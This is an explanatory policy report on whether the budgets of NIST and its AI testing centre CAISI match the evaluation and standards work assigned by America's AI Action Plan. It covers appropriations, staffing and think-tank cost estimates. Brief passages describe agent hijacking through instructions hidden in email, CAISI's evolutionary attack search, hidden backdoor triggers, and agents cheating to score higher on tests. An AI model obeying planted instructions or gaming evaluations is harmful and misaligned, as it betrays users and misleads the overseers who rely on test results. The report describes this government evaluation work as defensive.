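# Do the budgets of NIST and CAISI match the evaluation work in America's AI Action Plan? What policy groups say

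## What the Action Plan asks NIST and CAISI to do

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. The plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects from power grids to deepfake evidence in court. It assigns much of the work on testing AI models and setting AI standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a small centre inside it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan came with no funding, and NIST was facing layoffs and proposed cuts that year. Think tanks, advocacy groups, companies and officials have since argued about whether the two bodies have the means to do this work.

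### NIST and its AI centre

NIST is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and keeps a national database of software vulnerabilities. It does not regulate companies, which follow its standards because they find them useful or because a customer or another agency requires it. Two parts of NIST do most of its work on AI. The Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and maintains the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CAISI tests the most capable models, known as frontier models, and deals with the companies that make them.

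The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, focused on reducing risks from models and on watermarks that help people tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations, and it and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested models together before release. It also founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which NIST brought in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

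Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* pointed out that the new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The duties changed less, as the centre stayed inside NIST and went on writing guidance, testing models and seeking voluntary agreements with developers. It was to look for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick added a duty to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". FedScoop judged the main role "more or less the same". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, seems to have agreed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards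 and Innovation* quotes him on "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson thought lawmakers next had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

The centre's name changed again in 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST last edited its old topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre was probably renamed in the two weeks after the order,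 and probably because of it. The centre's mission hardly changed. The first duty on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the one in the 2025 announcement reproduced by SSTI, an innovation-policy organisation, with "SI" in place of "AI". The plan and most of the argument over the centre's budget still use the name CAISI.

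### The seventeen taskings

A tasking is an action that the plan recommends to a named agency. CAISI counted seventeen taskings for itself on a December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. NIST (2026) counted over 25 for the whole agency in slides for its advisory committee in March 2026. Both counts match the plan's text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan names CAISI in seventeen actions, though one appears twice in identical words, under frontier-model risks and under biosecurity. Nine more actions mention NIST without CAISI, for a total of 26.

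One of those nine is for NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework so that it no longer refers to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, or climate change. NIST is also to help develop the science of measuring AI models, convene its AI Consortium of outside organisations, and start projects in fields like healthcare and agriculture that would speed up the development of standards and measure how much AI raises productivity. It is to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its deepfake programme, into a formal guideline. In the other four, NIST has a supporting role, for instance in the Defense Department's guidance on responsible AI and in the growth of a financial market for computing power.

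CAISI's seventeen sort roughly into five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Taskings | An example from the plan | What doing it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building evaluations | 3 | "Build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations" | Writing test tasks and marking schemes, building simulated environments, replacing tests that models have outgrown |
| Running evaluations on US and foreign models | 4 | Assess adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, "including the possibility of backdoors" | Getting access to the model, finding the computing power to run it, having specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry interpret the results |
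| Writing standards and guidance | 5 | Create technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with defence and intelligence bodies and industry | Workshops, a search for gaps in existing standards, drafts, public comment, revision |
| Recruiting experts | 1 | "Prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers" | Competing with AI companies for engineers and research scientists, and finding cyber and biosecurity specialists |
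| Sharing findings with agencies and industry | 4 | Convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare practice on building evaluations | Running meetings, briefing other agencies, passing results to developers in confidence |

Two of these classifications are debatable. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency leads a programme on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and related problems, with CAISI as a partner. It counts here as building evaluations because no other category fits better. A hackathon in which academics probe AI systems for weaknesses counts as running evaluations.

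CAISI leads only three of the seventeen projects outright, all of them evaluations: of frontier models for national security risks, of adversaries' models for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. In four others, another agency does the main work and CAISI contributes or advises. These are the interpretability programme, a Homeland Security centre for sharing information about AI threats, an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, and the government's playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. Most of the rest are joint efforts.

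Some of the work was also under way before the plan. In its March slides, NIST listed an experiment on hijacking AI agents under the measurement science task. The centre had written up that experiment in January 2025, half a year before the plan was published. For the twice-yearly meetings on evaluation practice, NIST listed a public webinar series by the Information Technology Laboratory, although the plan assigns those meetings to CAISI. Part of the plan therefore endorsed work NIST was already doing, so the added burden is smaller than a count of the tasks suggests.

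Other items had barely begun by March 2026, eight months after the plan. NIST had only a planned approach for the data-centre standards. It would hold a workshop with industry and look for places where existing standards fall short for AI, then draft a baseline with stricter add-ons and fit the result onto its existing cybersecurity controls. NIST had also not yet released the revised Risk Management Framework.

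Guidance takes a long time to write, even when the subject is ready for it, because NIST consults the public. Its draft on automated evaluations was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. A request for information on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) drew about 400 submissions, which staff have to read. Agents have since become a larger part of the centre's work. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes an effort to let agents work securely for their users and alongside one another.

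### From a new Chinese model to a published result

The evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest example of what a tasking involves. CAISI's list of publications at NIST includes an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, another of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and items on two models from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (released on 16 June 2026) and GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.2 was easy to obtain because it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines. For closed American models, CAISI depends on the developer's cooperation. As of March 2026, it had memoranda of understanding with three frontier laboratories. These gave it privileged access to models before and after release, and waived the terms of service so that its staff could try to break the models' safeguards. An open model needs no such agreement, but the evaluators have to find the computing power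 to run it.

Evaluators usually test general capabilities with automated tasks in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. A comparison with American models is fair only if they run those models on the same tasks under the same conditions. They also need to check the scores, because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) may be statistically weak, and evaluators often leave the marking to another language model, which makes mistakes. Agents also sometimes cheat to score higher, and CAISI has published research on this problem.

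CAISI needs outside experts for the national security tests. In cybersecurity, the tests measure whether a model can find vulnerabilities and write programs that exploit them. In biology and chemistry, they measure, among other things, how well it can predict and design biological molecules. The TRAINS taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, supplies expertise that a small centre could hardly keep on staff. CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations.

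A model can also endanger the person using it. An agent that reads a user's email may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which researchers call agent hijacking. To test for this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built an evolutionary search program that generates many candidate attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. CAISI measures a model's security by how much effort it takes to find a successful attack. NIST uses this method because security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. NIST reported that Chinese models were more vulnerable on this test than the leading American ones.

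Backdoors are harder to assess. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The plan has CAISI assess whether adversaries' systems might contain backdoors, but in December 2025 CAISI still listed "the feasibility of backdoor detection" as a research subject. If nobody knows how to detect backdoors reliably, finding none is weak evidence that a system has none, however many people work on the assessment.

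Finally, the staff compare a model's answers to political questions with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and look for censorship. NIST concluded in a slide heading that "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". CAISI then writes up its findings for the national security agencies and, "as appropriate", for the public. The plan's phrase gives CAISI a good deal of discretion over what to publish, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about eight weeks after GLM-5.2, and most of the testing had to start over.

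### Recommendations without money

Each list of actions in the plan is headed "Recommended Policy Actions". Most items are phrased as orders ("Publish", "Convene", "Evaluate"), and only a few use "should", such as the one saying that CAISI and other bodies "should coordinate" the hackathon. With either wording, an agency that neglects a recommendation breaks no law, but the officials in charge answer to the president and so have strong reason to follow it.

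America's AI Action Plan contains no spending figures. It recommends that NIST and other agencies "invest" in automated laboratories but doesn't say how much, and it mentions neither posts nor salaries when it discusses recruiting leading researchers. The White House could not have settled the funding in such a document anyway, since federal agencies depend on Congress for their money.

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which Congress may ignore. Congress then passes appropriations, which provide the actual money for a fiscal year that runs from October to September. A separate kind of law, called an authorization, sets up a body and permits a level of spending but provides no money.

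In June 2026 CAISI still had no statutory authorization of its own. The commerce secretary had decided its form, and a later secretary could presumably change it. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Such a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate money for its staff.

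## The money and staff available, and how policy groups responded

Complaints about NIST's budget predate the Action Plan. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a January 2025 memo by Robusto for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the agency "chronically underfunded". Congress had given NIST $10 million in FY2024 to set up the AI Safety Institute but had also cut the agency's total budget by more than 10 percent. NIST had to fund both research and repairs to its failing buildings from what remained. Robusto wanted Congress to grant NIST's request for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in FY2025. More than 90 organisations supported the request, including OpenAI, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, and Senate appropriators had agreed to fund it in full. The House proposal for NIST was $83.5 million below the agency's request.

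### The layoffs of early 2025

In February 2025 the press reported that the administration planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees at NIST, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss than other staff. The AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old, so the plan would probably have affected it more than the rest of NIST. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the advocacy group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, similarly said that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector. He thought the savings "would be trivial" and asked senior officials to make exceptions.

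Two days later Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, put the number at 497. He argued that the dismissals would work against Trump's own aim of American dominance in AI, since the government was already short of specialists. He also expected state legislators to take the layoffs as a sign that Washington could not enforce AI laws, and to write more of their own. He answered the argument that AI would advance faster without NIST's more cautious staff by saying that NIST doesn't set AI strategy and mostly does the technical work on policies that others have chosen. This is a better defence of NIST as a whole than of the AI institute, which the Biden administration had created for its own safety agenda, and Frazier admitted that cuts there surprised him less. He also overstated the loss when he wrote of "500 AI experts", because the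 plan covered all probationary employees, including people who worked on semiconductor programmes.

It is hard to say how many of the 497 lost their jobs. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,675 laboratory positions for FY2025, but the staff who worked that year amounted to only 2,218 full-time equivalents. NIST reduced the positions to 2,450 for FY2026. These figures do not separate dismissals from resignations, retirements and vacant positions, and they exclude the semiconductor office. NIST's AI programme as a whole grew from 67 full-time equivalents in FY2025 to a planned 82 in FY2026, though CAISI could still have shrunk within it.

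NIST also committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI in FY2025. It planned to commit about $70 million in FY2026, about $14 million more than that year's new money, so it evidently carried the remainder forward. NIST gives no reason for the delay. Staff losses may have contributed, since NIST needs people to run projects and sign contracts, but late decisions in the Commerce Department could have had the same effect.

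### A proposed cut and a coalition's request

In March 2025 Congress extended the FY2024 budget terms to the end of September instead of passing a new budget for the year. The AI Safety Institute could therefore still use up to $10 million, but it did not receive the extra $47.7 million. On 2 May the White House published an outline of its FY2026 budget request. In it, the White House proposed cutting NIST by $325 million and complained, as MeriTalk reported, that NIST awards had paid for "curricula that advance a radical climate agenda". The outline had a single line for NIST and did not mention the agency's AI work.

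Two weeks later, 24 organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to ask for the $47.7 million again. The signatories included Anthropic, the Federation of American Scientists, the Center for Democracy and Technology, ARI, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025), which published the letter. NIST had drawn up the figure in March 2024 for FY2025, under President Biden, and the coalition apparently reused it because the new administration had not yet published a detailed budget for NIST. The figure predates the Action Plan by 16 months, so it is not an estimate of what the plan's tasks would cost.

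When Lutnick renamed the centre in June, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, urged the administration to work with Congress so that CAISI and NIST would have "the necessary resources", CIO Dive reported. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the chance to share its experience with CAISI but did not mention the budget.

In July a House panel in effect accepted the administration's proposed cut to NIST's laboratories but added earmarks, money that Congress directs to named outside projects and that NIST cannot use for its own work. The panel's bill gave NIST $1.28 billion, which MeriTalk described as an increase of nearly $123 million, but almost $273 million of the total was for earmarks. Excluding earmarks, NIST's laboratories would have received about $707 million, roughly $150 million less than in FY2025. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee,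 the administration had proposed a cut of about that size to research and standards work. The committee refused the cut in its own bill.

### Reactions to the Action Plan

Policy groups reviewed the Action Plan within days, but few looked at whether NIST had the budget for the work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University went through the plan section by section and described the work for NIST and CAISI, but did not assess their resources. It commented on only one agency's budget, that of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

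Three staff members at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) commented on resources, but none said how much would be adequate. Jenny Marron, its director of policy, pointed out that the government had cut budgets and staff and that agencies would have to make trade-offs, which could make the plan hard to carry out. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien welcomed how much work the plan gave CAISI, because the centre's survival had been in doubt a month and a half earlier. They wrote that it would be important "to adequately resource it".

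### What Congress provided for 2026

Congress settled the FY2026 budget in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year and after a record government shutdown. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. NIST received $1.85 billion. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanies the bill, in which Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" of its AI money on expanding this work through CAISI. The bill also required agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs.

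The table compares that year with the years before and after it. The figures come mainly from NIST's budget submission and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials. The Scientific and Technical Research and Services account (STRS) pays for the laboratories and for CAISI. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means that the House totals do not list the figure separately.

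| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | up to 10 | up to 10 | 27 | – |
| All NIST work on AI | 51 | 56 | 73 | – |
| Laboratory programmes, including AI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks in STRS | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| STRS total | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| AI staff (full-time equivalent) | 67 | 82 | 111 | – |
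| Laboratory staff (full-time equivalent) | 2,218 | 2,281 | 2,310 | – |

The $55 million in the FY2026 figures covers all of NIST's AI work, though people often mistake it for CAISI's budget. CAISI's share is less than a fifth. Most of the work takes place outside CAISI, for instance in the Information Technology Laboratory.

Congress told NIST to spend "up to" $10 million on CAISI, so NIST could have spent only $4 million and still complied. It seems to have used the full amount, though, because its later budget documents put CAISI's existing base at $11 million. The documents do not explain the extra $1 million.

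The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts $15 million for CAISI instead of $10 million because it includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to help agencies replace old computer systems. NIST's accounts for FY2025 show a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA for "IT modernization". This is close to the difference and may be the loan, though the accounts name neither the fund nor CAISI. The $10 million figure is a better measure of what CAISI can spend every year, because a loan does not recur and is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

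Funding for NIST's laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in FY2026, a cut of 1.6 percent before inflation. The total for STRS rose by $392 million, or 46 percent, but this is misleading because Congress added $405.3 million in earmarks for outside projects. NIST's budget submission and the slides agree on this. The stopgap budget for FY2025 contained no earmarks, so the full amount counts as an increase. Without earmarks, NIST's whole budget grew by about $27 million, and the increase went to repairs and maintenance of its buildings.

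AI fared better than most of the laboratories' work, with a budget increase of $5 million, and quantum science gained $28 million. Core metrology, the basic measurement research and calibration that NIST has done for over a century, lost the most, falling from $389 million to $332 million. Congress spared NIST the deeper cut that the administration wanted, but the laboratories still had slightly less money after the Action Plan than before it.

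### ARI's letter of April 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories wrote to House appropriators on 21 April 2026 about the next year's budget. They urged Congress to "not only maintain these funding levels but increase them" so that NIST and CAISI could support the Action Plan. They also described the $10 million for CAISI as "allocated", although it is a maximum rather than a fixed sum.

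The 26 signatories included think tanks (IFP, Third Way and New America's Open Technology Institute), AI safety organisations like FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and academics at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association also signed. Eleven of the 26 had signed the letter of May 2025. Anthropic, which had also signed the earlier letter, did not sign this one, and neither did any other developer of leading commercial models.

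In 2025 the coalition wrote about preventing misuse of AI and protecting public safety. A year later it put American innovation and competitiveness first, which was presumably the better way to approach a Republican Congress. The later letter shows that people who disagree about much of AI policy agreed that NIST needed more money, but the coalition no longer said how much.

### The budget for 2027

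By then, the administration had come to support a larger CAISI. For FY2027, NIST requested $27 million for CAISI, $16 million more than its existing $11 million. Gates and Szakal's slides give $28 million, apparently because they assign CAISI the whole increase in NIST's AI budget, about $1 million of which is an adjustment for inflation.

About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations that promote "free speech and American values". NIST planned 34 new positions, including AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity. It expected a quarter of that staff time to go unfilled in the first year. Salaries and benefits would take about $5 million, and most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment, and communications and utilities.

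With the funding increase, NIST aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rather than four, and twelve a year from 2029. Four reports a year is very few when a single Chinese company can release two models eight weeks apart. Even with twelve, CAISI would have to choose which models to test. The targets also cover only published reports, and by November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

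The request would cut far more from other laboratory programmes than it would add to CAISI. AI was the only laboratory programme that would grow by more than an adjustment for inflation. Together, the others would lose about $132 million compared with FY2026, including $28 million from quantum science and $19 million from biotechnology. Cybersecurity would lose $3 million, although NIST needs that programme for some of its own assignments, such as the security standards for AI data centres. The request showed no loss of positions in any of these programmes. In quantum science and biotechnology, NIST planned to spend less on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment.

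The administration had therefore met half of the coalition's request. ARI and its allies wanted more for NIST as well as CAISI, and nine of the plan's tasks go to NIST with no mention of CAISI.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its own bill on 15 May. The bill kept NIST's total well above the request, mainly because it restored a programme for small manufacturers and added $274.6 million in earmarks. It gave the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the request. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut from FY2026 at $119 million. If CAISI received $27 million under this bill, the other laboratories would have to absorb the cost. The House Science Committee's bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year, as Roll Call reported, but would not provide the money.

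Senate appropriators released a draft only on 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money should support. The summary has no figure for CAISI. It also does not separate laboratory money from earmarks, so the total is of little use in judging whether the laboratories would avoid the cut. The signs are fairly good, since the Senate kept most civilian research budgets close to their FY2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

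None of these proposals is law. NIST is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends the previous year's funding until 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reported that Democrats had failed to add limits on "pocket rescissions", in which the White House withdraws appropriated money so late in the fiscal year that Congress has no time to object. More than 16 months after the Action Plan, CAISI still has the $10 million ceiling that Congress set for the AI Safety Institute in FY2024, and the money for its 34 new positions has not arrived.

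## What the assigned work would cost

The White House put no price on the Action Plan, but think tanks have tried to estimate its cost. The most detailed attempt is Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis's report for IFP (2026) on the cost of preparing the government for new AI breakthroughs. It came out on 13 May 2026, two days before House appropriators reported their bill for 2027. Weinbaum and Tellis concluded that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the $10 million ceiling in its current appropriation.

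### How IFP reached $84 million

Weinbaum and Tellis based their estimate for IFP on the plan's taskings for CAISI and Lutnick's June 2025 announcement, so it covers slightly more than the plan assigns to CAISI. It leaves out the nine taskings that go to NIST without CAISI. They sorted the centre's work into four workstreams: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI and running the evaluations, and sharing findings with industry and other countries. They decided how many people each would need by talking to members of evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in bodies like UK AISI.

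IFP estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and overhead. The multiplier is based on the ratio of running costs to salaries in NIST's laboratory budget. IFP used the same rate for everyone, and concedes that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

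IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, Chinese propaganda and backdoors. It would also write baseline standards, hold the twice-yearly meetings and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would have no staff for the interpretability programme or the hackathon, and almost none for the Homeland Security centre meant to share information about AI threats. It also could not add AI incidents to industry's response standards. An "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million, could do all of this. It would also test models more often and on more subjects, and help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects.

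The limited version would therefore keep the three evaluation projects that CAISI leads outright and give up joint or supporting work. It would cost almost the same as the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. But IFP published its estimate after the request, so the match is weak evidence that either figure is right. IFP objects that NIST drew up the request before two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed how much better AI had become at cyberattacks.

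### Rebuilding the sum

The four workstreams cost $52 million in the equipped version. IFP adds support staff, one for every six to ten technical employees, and 10 percent for other overhead. It then adds 10 percent of that base for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. The table takes the four workstream costs directly from IFP and calculates the other amounts from the $52 million using these rates.

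| Item | Cost ($ million) | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| **Four workstreams** | **52.0** | **149** |
| Leadership and support staff | 5.2–8.7 | 15–25 |
| Other overhead (10%) | 5.7–6.1 | – |
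| Contracts and grants (10%) | 6.3–6.7 | – |
| Computing (8%) | 5.0–5.3 | – |
| **Total** | **74–79** | **about 165–175** |

This leaves $5 million to $10 million that IFP's written explanation does not account for. The sum would reach $84 million with about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical employees, so IFP may have counted more leadership and support posts than its ratio suggests. The 10 percent for other overhead is also questionable, because the $350,000 already includes overhead. Removing that 10 percent would lower the total by $7 million to $8 million.

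CAISI's current $10 million budget would pay for 28 people at $350,000 each, with almost nothing left for computing. If the cost of each employee also includes a share of other overhead, contracts and computing, it rises to about $454,000, and the budget would pay for 22 people.

NIST's budget request for 2027 includes a $16 million increase for 34 new positions, or about $470,000 per position. That is close to the rate above, but NIST would divide the money differently, spending less than a third of it on salaries and benefits in the first year.

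### How far the estimate could move

The number of staff affects the total most, and choosing it is largely a matter of judgement. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) estimate that CAISI needs $59.2 million a year. They assume $342,000 per employee, nearly the same as IFP, because they too start near the top of the federal pay scale and multiply by 1.8. But they budget for only 100 people, while $84 million at IFP's rates would pay for about 185. Their proposed staff includes ten cyber experts, ten biologists, ten people to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models and twenty general AI and evaluation scientists. They also set aside $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, almost three times what IFP allows for contracts and grants. They do not explain why the centre needs 100 people rather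 than 60 or 150.

IFP ties its staffing estimates more closely to the taskings, but some of the taskings are open-ended. The cost of holding two meetings a year is easy to estimate, but detecting backdoors is an open research problem, and IFP writes that staff working on it "could scale much further before hitting diminishing returns". It calls its staffing estimate for this work conservative, partly because researchers outside government can do much of it.

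The work can also be priced per published report. Weinbaum and Tellis do not say how many models either version of the centre would test in a year. But NIST is requesting about $11 million for rapid testing, and would eventually raise the number of published reports from four a year to twelve, so each extra report would cost roughly $1.4 million. At that price, reporting on two models a month would take about $28 million more than CAISI has now, before any work on standards. This estimate is crude because the same money would also pay for tests that NIST never publishes, and the cost per report might fall with practice.

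Higher pay would raise the total. In November 2025, a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid between $200,000 and $370,000 plus shares, according to Egan and colleagues, while the best-paid AI evaluation post in NIST's FY2025 budget submission paid $164,000. If CAISI paid all 149 people in the four workstreams $285,000, the middle of OpenAI's range, salaries and benefits would rise by about $17 million, bringing the total to just over $100 million. This is unlikely, because CAISI would need special authority to pay above the top of the standard scale, and IFP would use that authority only for senior researchers and team leaders. NIST seems to plan on paying less than IFP assumes. Its request works out to roughly $200,000 in salary and benefits for a full year of one person's work, compared with about $250,000 at IFP's salary.

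Computing would have to cost several times what IFP assumes to change the result much. Egan and colleagues allow $5 million for it, and IFP's 8 percent comes to between $5 million and $6 million. Doubling that amount would only raise the total to about $90 million. The cost could well double, since longer tests need more computing and the tasks that models can complete keep getting longer. In August 2026 IFP estimated that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. Evaluators also run each test many times, because they have to try several set-ups to find the best a model can do.

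A secure facility would cost far more. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+, with a computing cluster that could withstand attacks by foreign states. The cluster would be small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. According to the memo, some evaluations need a model's weights, and a government holding the weights of a leading closed model becomes a target for thieves.

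Most of this cost is for things outside the Action Plan. CAISI+ would also send emergency warnings to the president and pay for basic research on AI safety. CAISI can already test closed models through its agreements with developers, but if the centre had to hold those models itself, IFP's computing budget would be far too small. FAS suggests borrowing computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories for less sensitive work, which would save some of the money.

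IFP's most doubtful assumption is that finished tests will "run for many years before needing major updates", so that the staff who build them can later move to other work. Many tests have become too easy for new models much sooner. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models scored 36 percent on one set of PhD-level science questions in 2023 and 85 percent in 2025. Once several models score near the maximum, the test is no longer useful for comparing them. Tests that simulate a cyberattack may last longer than a list of questions, but CAISI would probably need its test builders permanently, and would have to hire others for the work IFP wants them to do later.

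Help from elsewhere in government would lower the figure. IFP already assumes that Homeland Security and the Department of Energy will share the work on biological, chemical and nuclear tests, and that industry will do most of the testing of general abilities. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory could take on more of the standards. If other bodies did a quarter of the work on developing evaluations and standards and a quarter of the work with industry and other countries, the workstreams would cost almost $9 million less. Including support staff and overheads, the total would fall by about $14 million, to $70 million. Taxpayers would save much less, because the other bodies would have costs of their own. NIST's other laboratories would also struggle to take on unfunded work while the administration and the House want to cut their budgets.

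IFP campaigns for this money as well as estimating how much is needed. It signed the April 2026 letter that asked House appropriators to increase NIST's funding. In its summary, IFP says CAISI needs "at least" $84 million, but its heading over the final sum reads "up to $84M". In August IFP again urged Congress to provide at least $84 million, but it now also wanted CAISI to advise senior officials directly, write guidelines on managing rapid improvements in AI, and help lead a consortium on technology for verifying how AI developers use their computers. IFP did not change the figure to account for these extra duties, which suggests that $84 million had become a slogan as much as an estimate. But IFP published its rates and assumptions, so critics can check them.

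### The comparison with Britain

UK AISI does similar work, so its budget is the obvious comparison. Britain's science and technology department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, to maintain its existing operations (DSIT, 2025). At the October 2026 exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

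The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for UK AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If UK AISI spent this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have about £100 million ($134 million) a year in total.

IFP's $84 million is close to the British budget before that increase, and IFP presents this as a sign that its figure is reasonable. But IFP used UK AISI's staffing as a guide for the estimate, so some resemblance was to be expected. The British figure is better evidence on its own because it is what a government with similar aims has chosen to spend, though it does not prove that Britain needs to spend that much.

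IFP also compares the two countries by share of government spending, and calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. This looks too high, possibly because IFP counted only part of British public spending. $850 million is 0.012 percent of a federal budget of about $7 trillion. UK AISI's £66 million is the same share of £550 billion, but British public spending totals roughly £1.3 trillion. Using that total, the American equivalent would be about $350 million.

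Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs. The absolute sum is the fairer comparison, because testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London, whatever the size of the government. The United States has more agencies to brief, but CAISI can also borrow experts from its national laboratories and intelligence agencies.

### The figures before Congress

The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from FY2027 to FY2032. At IFP's rates, that would pay for about 44 people. The $20 million is $7 million less than the administration had requested for FY2027.

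Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. According to a compliance briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions, he had proposed the same amount three weeks earlier in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the funding question to delay the bill, and promised to work with its sponsors on the amount.

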